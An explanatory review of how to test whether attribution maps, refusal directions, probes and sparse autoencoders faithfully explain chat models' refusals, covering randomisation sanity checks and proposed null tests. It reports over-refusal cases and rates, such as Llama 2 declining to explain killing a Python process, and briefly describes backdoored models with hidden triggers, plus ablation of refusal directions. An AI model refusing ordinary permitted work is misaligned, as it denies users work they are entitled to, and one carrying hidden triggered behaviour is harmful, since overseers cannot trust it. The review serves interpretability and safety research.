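# Testing whether concept-level explanations of refusal and harmful outputs are faithful

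## What a faithful explanation of a refusal would have to show

Companies train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to decline certain requests. A model asked for help building a weapon, for example, will usually refuse. But models also refuse some harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal, and comply with some harmful ones, which researchers call harmful compliance. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a case of over-refusal from Meta's Llama 2. A user asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, and the model declined, saying it could not advise on harming a living being.

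There are two usual ways to explain such a reply. One is to score each word of the prompt by its influence on the reply, which would presumably attribute the refusal mostly to "kill". The other is to find a pattern of numbers inside the model that goes with refusing and label it "harmfulness" or "refusal". Either explanation can be convincing but wrong about the model, and a developer who believes a wrong explanation will fix the wrong thing. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what causes the model's output, regardless of how convincing it looks.

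Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found almost no correlation between over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless prompts, and the rate at which it produces harmful output (r = −0.032). On the OR-Bench test prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and produced harmful output on 0.30% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%, and Airavata-7B did worse on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. The correlation is across models, so a single mechanism might still control both rates within each model. But nobody can infer one rate from the other, and an explanation that fits a model's refusals of harmful prompts still needs a separate check on harmless ones.

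### Scoring refusal and harm

Researchers have to identify refusals before they can explain them. Studies work with thousands of replies, so researchers use a program to label them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three common methods: a list of stock phrases, a small classifier trained on labelled replies, and a judge model, which is a general-purpose language model instructed to label the reply.

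Phrase matching takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it misses many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", with the labels of two human annotators on 200 replies from 32 models. When the list flagged a refusal, it was right 93.0% of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones in which the model declined indirectly. GPT-4o, used as a judge, labelled 94.0% of the replies correctly.

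The gap is narrower on other material. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected replies to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test that pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. On the 401 replies that the annotators labelled unanimously, phrase matching agreed with them 90.0% of the time and WildGuard, a trained classifier, 96.3%. On the full set, scored against the majority vote, WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5%. The drop came from replies that ask for clarification, or that claim a limitation but still help a little. People don't agree on whether those are refusals, so there is no settled label to score them against.

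Phrase matching is also weak for comparing models at different stages of training, because it relies on stock phrases that a model has to learn first. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a base model of the Gemma family (one that has not yet had instruction training) had an over-refusal rate of 0.4% by phrase matching and 3.2% by LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier. For the fine-tuned versions, LlamaGuard-3 usually gave the lower rate. Phrase matching therefore tends to show a bigger effect of fine-tuning than the classifier does on the same replies.

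Judge models can also make the opposite error and label answers as refusals. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human checkers reviewed 500 replies that a judge had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27.2% of them. The errors were concentrated in models that give rambling, hedged replies. For one of these, FANAR-1.9B, correcting the labels cut the study's estimate of cultural knowledge lost to safety training from 20.5% to 1.9%, while the estimates for 24 of the 26 models held steady or rose slightly.

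Harm is harder to score than refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas ran two judge models from different families over all their replies. The judges' rates correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge found ten times as much harmful compliance as the other (1.12% against 0.11%). Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six judges and found them fairly dependable on violence but much less so on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most replies unsafe and the other judges did not. High raw agreement can be misleading. When the researchers translated the advice replies into five languages, Command-A gave the same safety verdict 98.67% of the time because it called nearly everything safe. After a correction for chance,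 its agreement was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Some of the errors bear directly on explanations of refusal. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take speech as input, blinded annotators checked 500 of a judge's verdicts and found that it had called 43 safe replies unsafe and only 3 unsafe replies safe. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous.

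When a researcher changes something inside a model and counts refusals before and after by matching phrases, the matching errors don't average out. Suppose the change turns "I cannot help with that" into a polite change of subject. The model still refuses, but phrase matching records a loss of refusal. The researcher has then explained the model's use of certain phrases rather than its refusal.

### Attribution: scoring the parts of the prompt

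An attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. A saliency map shows these scores as colours over an image or text. The output has to be a single number, $f(x)$, which for refusal could be the log-probability that the reply begins "I cannot". A prompt enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the two gradient formulas below, $x_i$ is one of those numbers, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding.

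The simplest method multiplies each input by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradients describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point to the trouble this causes, known as saturation: the gradient can be close to zero for a feature on which the model depends heavily, because the output has already levelled off. Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a baseline input $\hat{x}$ that stands for "nothing there" and adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

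$$a_i = (x_i - \hat{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\hat{x} + t(x - \hat{x})\big)}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

These scores add up to $f(x) - f(\hat{x})$, a property called completeness, but they depend on the choice of baseline $\hat{x}$. For images, the default baseline is all zeros, which is black, so the method underestimates the importance of black objects. For text, it is unclear how to represent an absent word, because models are rarely trained on inputs with missing words.

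Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the $n$ tokens of the prompt, $N$ is the whole set of them, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in the subset $S$ are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \Big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Big]$$

The sum is the average change in the output when token $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added one at a time. The number of subsets of tokens doubles with each extra token, so practical tools such as SHAP estimate it.

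An invented example shows how much the three methods can disagree. Suppose a prompt contains two suspicious words, represented by $x_1$ and $x_2$, which each equal 1 when the word is present and 0 at the baseline. If either word is enough for a refusal, the refusal score is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. A slight change in either input at the actual prompt doesn't change this score, so gradient times input gives both words zero, while integrated gradients and Shapley values give each word ½. Now suppose the score is $x_1 x_2^2$, so that refusal needs both words. Gradient times input gives 1 and 2, which add up to three times the actual score. Integrated gradients give ⅓ and ⅔, and Shapley values give ½ and ½. All of these values are calculated correctly. As Wang and colleagues observe, there are as many unknown attribution scores as inputs but only one output to account for, so the output alone does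 not determine the scores. Researchers add requirements such as completeness to narrow the choice, but a method can meet them without producing a useful explanation.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say attribution is useful for debugging and first audits but insufficient when someone needs to know how the model computed its answer. They also repeat a warning from Adebayo and colleagues (2018) that some saliency methods are insensitive to the model's parameters.

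### Concept methods: naming something inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat models, researchers call the main list the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

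Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention adds its output. Attention (Attn) mostly moves information between tokens, and the MLP works on each token separately. Because layers only add to the stream, what an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless something cancels it, and an experimenter can add a vector too.

Concept methods look for a concept vector, a direction in a model's activations that represents a human concept. They rely on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

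The most common recipe for refusal is the difference-in-means vector. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at a fixed layer and token, average within each set, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Researchers call a vector a refusal direction if adding or removing it changes whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues popularized the term in 2024.

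A second method is to train a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the two sets apart. The probe estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the weight vector $w$ serves as the concept vector. Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, are of this type.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start without a concept in mind. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

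$$h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The directions $d_j$ are the decoder vectors of its latents, and $z_j$ is how strongly latent $j$ is active. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the rewriting plus a penalty on the total size of the $z_j$, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. After training, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a latent is most active and proposes a label, such as "requests for help with a crime".

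There are two standard ways to intervene with a vector $v$. Steering adds $v$ to an activation $h$ while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v, $ where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Directional ablation removes the activation's component along $v$, $h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$, where $r$ is $v$ rescaled to length one.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show what the operations do. If the harmful prompts have a mean activation of (3, 1) and the harmless ones have a mean of (1, 1), the difference in means is (2, 0), and the unit vector along it is (1, 0).

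Suppose a new prompt has the activation (2.5, 4). Its reading along the direction is its first coordinate, 2.5. This is above 2, the midpoint between the two groups, so the prompt counts as harmful by this measure. Ablation removes the 2.5 and leaves (0, 4), which puts the first coordinate below the harmless average of 1. Steering the harmless mean (1, 1) with the vector at strength one gives the harmful mean (3, 1), because the vector is defined as the difference between the two means.

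A probe fitted to the same data may give the opposite result. Suppose that within each group both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. For bell-shaped groups of equal size, the best linear classifier then has weights of about (2.67, −1.33). Its boundary passes through (2, 1), and the new prompt scores 2.67 × 0.5 − 1.33 × 3, or about −2.67, which puts it on the harmless side. This is reasonable, because a harmless prompt with a second coordinate of 4 would typically have a first coordinate of 2.5, as this one does. So two reasonable concept vectors for "harmful", from the same data, give opposite readings of the same activation, and we can't yet tell which of them, if either, is related to how the model behaves.

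### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in the form that much later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is true of the model. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case. Their example is a criminal court judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but false account of how the model arrived at it.

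They conclude from this that researchers should never test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation is good. If people could tell, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The same goes for comparing an explanation with the words that annotators think should have mattered. In the Python case, almost everyone would pick out "kill", but that shows how people make sense of the reply, not necessarily how the model produced it.

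An explanation can measurably help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions, although none of the highlights would describe how the model reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes the argument further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

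Concept methods are especially prone to giving explanations that sound plausible but aren't faithful. A saliency map highlights words and leaves the reader to work out what they have in common. A latent labelled "requests for help with a crime" already comes with an interpretation, which can sound just as plausible when the latent plays no part in the refusal.

How to test faithfulness instead is less settled. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests then in use rested on three assumptions: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way; a model treats similar inputs alike if and only if its reasoning about them is similar; and some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. They do not claim that these assumptions are true, and the independence assumption fails for the invented score $x_1 x_2^2$, where one word's contribution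 depends on the other. They also object to verdicts of "faithful" or "not faithful". An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic who looks long enough will always find an input on which the two differ. They want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. A refusal direction might explain well how a model handles requests about weapons but explain poorly how it handles requests for medical advice.

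### Four claims inside "this direction explains the refusal"

The claim "this direction explains the refusal" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. A test usually provides evidence about one or two of them.

The weakest claim is that the concept can be read from the activations, so that one can use them to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, or coming refusals from coming answers. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. A vector built from "yes" and "no" answers to the question whether the model was doing something dangerous separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing. That is enough for detecting such behaviour, but it explains little, since the two kinds of activation apparently lay so far apart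 that many directions would have separated them. In the two-dimensional example, the reading of 2.5 would be just as accurate if the first coordinate were a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer used, and the decision to refuse were made at some other token.

A stronger claim is that changing the concept changes the output. Steering and ablation test this directly, and neither would change the output if the model didn't use the direction. A positive result is good evidence that the direction can influence refusal, but a null result is harder to interpret because the model may also encode the same information elsewhere and use that instead.

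A still stronger claim is that the model ordinarily uses the direction when it refuses. An intervention can succeed even if this claim is false. Suppose a later layer in the toy model triggers refusal whenever the first coordinate exceeds 10, but no real prompt takes it past 4. Adding the vector (2, 0) five times to the harmless mean gives (11, 1), and the model refuses through a mechanism that ordinary refusals don't use. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can work through such unintended pathways. They add that even a direction that does control refusal may not be the model's only or complete representation of it.

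The remaining claim is that the label is right. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, tone and often length, and a difference of means captures all of these differences. Harm and refusal are also easy to confuse. Joad and colleagues sort prompts into four pools: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, and harmless and answered. To find SAE latents for refusal, they select those active more often on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered. This comparison excludes the model's mistakes, so every harmful prompt in it was refused and every harmless one was answered. A latent that tracks whether a request is harmful would therefore score the same as one that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. Distinguishing the two requires the excluded prompts, where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

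## Randomisation tests: scrambling the model, the labels or the concept

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test and found that some popular saliency methods gave almost the same picture for a trained image classifier as for one with random weights. Other researchers have since applied the same idea to text models, concept vectors and SAEs. A clear failure shows that a method is unfaithful, because its explanations don't depend on what the model has learned. Passing is much weaker evidence, since explanations can depend on the model and still describe it badly.

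### Scrambling the weights and the training labels

Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they reset layers to random values one after another, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the saliency map after each reset until the whole network was random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. In the single-layer version, they reset one layer and kept the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on each layer.

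They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Such a network can only have memorised its training set, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans. If an explanation stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it explained nothing about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

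Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are, and Adebayo and colleagues used four. Two were rank correlations, which measure how similarly the maps rank the pixels by importance. One kept the signs of the scores and the other dropped them. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch. The fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps.

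Plain gradients changed substantially under both tests. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps did not change under weight randomisation, whichever layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a coarser map called Grad-CAM, failed in the same way. Grad-CAM on its own counted as a pass, although on Inception v3 its SSIM scores were about as high as those of the two methods that failed. The verdict therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

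For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. After several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, the bird in the picture was still visible in the maps, and the rank correlation without signs stayed high. The correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. An invented strip of six pixels shows how this happens. Suppose their brightness values are (0, 0, 0, 9, 8, 0) and the trained network's gradients are (2, −1, 3, 1, −2, 1). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0, 9, −16, 0). With random gradients of (−1, 2, 1, −2, 1, 3), it gives (0, 0, 0, −18, 8, 0). The same two pixels stand out in both maps because the other four are black, so their scores are zero whatever the gradients are. But the signs have flipped, so the maps disagree about which pixel counts for the class and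 which against it, and a display that shows only the size of the scores hides that disagreement.

A map can thus look right because it shows the input. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps. They also worked out the gradient for a network with a single layer of random 3×3 filters. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the neighbouring units are active. Units across a uniform region are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant there and changes at edges. The architecture alone can therefore produce the outline of a bird, and a viewer who already believes that the network recognises birds by their outline will take the map as confirmation.

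### Text behaves differently from images

It isn't obvious that these failures carry over to language models, because prompts have no edges. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the cascading test on BERT, an early transformer that they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They compared integrated gradients with and without the multiplier $(x_i - \hat{x}_i)$, the factor that brings the input into the map.

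On images, the multiplier made the randomised maps look more like the original, and removing it roughly halved the SSIM between them. On text, the randomised maps lost their resemblance to the original with or without the multiplier, and the median cosine similarity was close to zero. This is because researchers score a token by adding up the scores of all the numbers in its embedding. The positive and negative scores largely cancel, so little of the input's own pattern remains.

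This is mildly encouraging for attribution on refusals, because a token map from integrated gradients probably depends on the model's weights. But the evidence comes from one small classifier, with ten random resets per layer and a handful of example sentences. That classifier chooses between two labels, whereas a chat model writes a reply. Cancellation also doesn't help a method that scores tokens by the size of their embeddings' gradients, since sizes cannot cancel.

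### Disputes about what a failure means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some saliency methods failed randomisation tests because of the images used. When the image is a handwritten digit, a trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network also responds to it because the image contains nothing else. The saliency maps for the two networks will therefore match even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the model.

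They restate the test as a causal question: how much does swapping the trained model for a random one change the map of a given image? The task affects both the model one trains and the images one tests on, so the answer has to take several tasks into account:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a model trained on task $t$, $M'$ is the random model, and the probability is the chance that an image like $x$ comes from task $t$. Adebayo and colleagues in effect included only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld built new tasks in which the relevant part of the image is known. In one, each image held two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on objects from the first of two lists. Guided Backpropagation passed, as plain gradients did, because it highlighted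 both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but worry that a properly designed test may be too easy to pass to tell methods apart. Their criticism also matters for choosing prompts. In "How do I kill a Python process?", "kill" is the only alarming word, so a method that favours rare or vivid words would mark it for any model. A much better test would be a prompt with two alarming words, only one of which the model has learned to react to.

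Guided Backpropagation does badly on tests that randomise a model's weights from the top down. But in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that it identified the image regions that mattered to the classifier better than the gradient methods did. They tested this by blurring the regions that each method's map rated highest. They attribute the conflicting results to two faults in the randomisation test.

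One problem is that noisy methods score well on the test. SSIM contains a term for how two patches vary together, and this term is close to zero for unrelated random patterns. A method that outputs random noise, which changes completely whenever the model changes, therefore scores almost perfectly. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy in this way, so part of their good score may come from the noise.

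Randomising from the top leaves much of the model unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single unit with random incoming weights. If one group of inputs is ten times as strong as another of equal size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input forward and add it to the layer's output, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have changed very little.

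Transformers have skip connections throughout, which form the residual stream, so resetting every layer above layer $k$ still leaves $h_k$ in the final sum. A cascading test on a chat model would therefore retain much of the original signal for many steps, and some resemblance between the new attribution and the original could be correct. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect on an explanation. Among methods that pass, a bigger change does not mean a better explanation.

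### Repaired versions of the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove these faults. One of their two versions of the test randomises the network from the bottom layer upwards and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that noise cancels out. The gradient methods scored worse under this test, as one would expect if noise had been helping them. But the widest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

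The other version drops the comparison of maps altogether. It measures how disordered the map is before and after resetting the whole network. Sort the scores of a map into bins, let $p_i$ be the share in bin $i$, and compute the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. The test score is the relative rise:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the map of the trained model and $\hat{e}$ the map of the random one. Suppose 90% of a map's scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If the scores spread evenly over ten bins after randomisation, the entropy is 2.30 and $q$ is about 6. A method that prints static has the same high entropy both times and scores zero.

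The new test changed the ranking of methods considerably. Guided Backpropagation, the best-known failure of 2018, now ranked above plain gradients. Every method's attributions changed at least somewhat when the network was randomised, so all of them passed the basic test, and no method was consistently best. The new test also has problems. Hedström and colleagues included a purely random attribution as a floor, and in some settings it ranked above Grad-CAM and two other real methods by small margins. They also scored the tests for reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The entropy version beat the original in 12 of 16 settings, but it scored only 0.55 to 0.74.

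The dispute has cast doubt on most of the detail, but nobody in it defends an explanation that is insensitive to the model. Whether Guided Backpropagation is insensitive in this way depends on the images, the order of randomisation and the similarity measure. Reporting that an attribution "passed the sanity checks" rules out one gross error, but gives no reason to prefer it over another method that also passed.

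### Comparing a concept with random concepts

For a concept vector, one can also scramble the concept and leave the model alone. Kim and colleagues built this into TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which they introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), published in its final form in 2018. The method asks how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a classifier's output for a class such as "zebra". The concept vector $v_C$ comes from a probe that separates striped images from others. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept, for one image $x$, is the slope of the score in that direction:

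$$S_C(x) = \nabla g\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v_C$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer and $g$ computes the class score from it. The version of the test in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) averages $S_C(x)$ over all images that the model assigns to the class.

Any vector gives some average, so that average means little without a comparison. The researcher repeats the procedure with random images in place of the striped ones and runs a two-sided t-test on the two sets of scores. If the random "concepts" score as well as the striped one, the result is no evidence that the model uses the striped concept.

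For refusal, $g$ could compute the log-probability that a reply begins "I cannot", and the concept could be violence. The null would come from vectors that separate one random batch of prompts from another. If the violence vector scores higher than these random vectors, the refusal score responds to that direction more than to an arbitrary one from the same layer. But the prompts in a random batch have nothing in common, so a vector for any coherent property, such as being phrased as a command, might also score higher. The p-value also depends on how many random batches the researcher chooses to run. Suppose the real and random scores differ by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each set. With 20 scores in each set the t-statistic is 0.6, which is far from significant, and with 500 it is 3.2, which is highly significant. The effect is equally small in both cases, so its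 size needs reporting alongside the p-value.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which proposes a way of reading concepts from a model's neurons, prescribes nine checks for every new combination of model and prompt set. Two are null comparisons of this kind, one of them adapted from TCAV's random sets, and a profile that fails either should not be interpreted. The other seven, such as those on prompt length and the number of prompts, only limit how far one can trust the reading. This order seems right, since there is little point in asking how a reading varies with prompt length if random prompts produce the same reading.

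### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs need a separate test, because nobody chooses their concepts in advance. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs the activations and how well short labels describe its latents. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those measures differ between a trained model and one that has never learned anything.

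They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several scrambled copies. One copy had the weights from before the first training step. Another had all its weights redrawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a third was the same but kept the trained word embeddings. In a stricter control, each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, so no word had a stable representation.

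To score the latents, Heap and colleagues had a language model write a label for each of 100 latents per SAE. The model then used the label to judge whether marked tokens in a set of texts were marked in the right places. The strict control scored near chance, while the random transformers scored close to the trained one, especially at larger sizes. The wider gap for the smallest models fits earlier work in which a similar score separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

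A random network can have interpretable latents, probably because the structure comes from language. Each word has a fixed embedding, and any one passage contains only a few of the many possible words and topics. If activations are a sum of a few such components, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, then multiplying them by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}$. The components $z$ are still there, in new directions, and an SAE can find them. Heap and colleagues show with small simulations that random networks can preserve this structure and may even sharpen it, but they do not determine which effect matters more in real transformers.

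They did find one clear difference. In the trained models, latents from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts. In the random models, they still responded to only one or a few tokens. We can therefore learn almost nothing about training from a latent labelled "the word *bomb*", but rather more from one labelled "requests for help with a crime" that is active on many differently worded requests. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs on trained models may well find learned features, but the usual average scores can't show that they have.

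### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and scrambled the SAE. They began with artificial data for which they knew the right answer, drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding up about 20 of them to make each "activation". They then trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

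When all directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents for every input, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations quite well from the wrong directions, so it could miss the triggers for refusal if they are rare in its training text.

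The true directions in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with handicapped ones. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the directions $d_j$. One handicapped version had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training. Another had a random encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. If the usual measures detect real concepts, the fully trained SAE should score much higher on them than the handicapped versions.

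It hardly won at all. The table gives the main comparison, for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

| Measure | Fully trained | Best handicapped version |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: how well a language model can predict from a latent's label where it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing: how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
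| Causal editing: how cleanly changing latents alters one fact and spares others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An edit in the last row might make the model place Paris in Japan while it continues to say that Parisians speak French.

The right-hand column shows the best handicapped version for each measure, and no single version does that well on all three. The fully random decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only about 0.55 on editing, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing. Across layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with three training runs each. At a later layer of Gemma, the probing gap was wider, at 0.81 against 0.76. Editing scores there were between 0.49 and 0.51 for every version, so that measure could hardly have distinguished them.

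The soft-frozen version is also not fully random, because training can turn a latent a long way towards a real concept. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of landing within 0.8 of any given concept, but partial alignment may be enough for a good editing score. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still permits a cosine of 0.31 with a new direction, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

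The versions with fully random parts are therefore the better evidence, and they still do uncomfortably well. A latent with a random direction can identify a concept with nearly the usual accuracy, because the researcher picks the best of 73,728 latents. Studies of refusal often pick latents in the same way, by comparing how they respond to two sets of prompts. A study that reports an SAE latent separating refused from answered prompts should also report the score of the best latent from a frozen SAE of the same size.

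### Three nulls for a refusal direction

These tests suggest three ways to scramble a refusal direction. Some steering studies compare their direction with a random or shuffled-label vector. A brief search found no study that ran all three scrambling tests on refusal and repeated the whole search for the direction each time, so what follows is a proposal, except for the findings about early checkpoints.

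The randomisation test that needs the least compute shuffles the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the prompts and recomputes the difference-in-means vector. If the shuffled vector changes refusals as much as the real one, the prompts' harmfulness was irrelevant, and the difference between any two batches of prompts would have had the same effect. If the real vector has a larger effect, something that differs between the harmful and harmless prompts matters. That could be harm, refusal, topic or tone, since shuffling removes all of these differences at once.

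The experimenter has to rescale a shuffled vector before steering with it, because it is shorter than the real one and would have less effect at the same strength for that reason alone. It is short because the two shuffled batches have nearly the same mean. With $n$ prompts in each batch, its expected squared length is about $2/n$ times the total variance of the activations. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the harmful and harmless means were (3, 1) and (1, 1), and each coordinate had variance 1 within each group. Mixing the groups raises the variance of the first coordinate to 2, so the total variance is 3. With 128 prompts per batch, the shuffled vector has a typical length of √(2 × 3/128), or about 0.22, compared with 2 for the real one.

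After rescaling, the shuffled vector may still point partly along the original vector, because chance usually puts a few more harmful prompts in one batch than in the other. In the example, two thirds of its squared length lies along that direction on average. The share is smaller with thousands of coordinates, but the direction that separates the groups still tends to be over-represented. An experimenter can prevent this by putting equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in each batch.

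This null scrambles only the labels used to compute the vector and leaves the model unchanged, whereas Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the labels used to train the model. The closer counterpart for refusal would be to train a copy of a model to refuse an arbitrary half of the prompts, harmful or not, so that harm and refusal are no longer linked. If the usual recipe still gave much the same vector, the vector would reflect the content of the prompts rather than what the model had learned to refuse. This test requires a training run, but it helps show whether the vector reflects harm rather than refusal, which shuffling the vector's labels cannot do.

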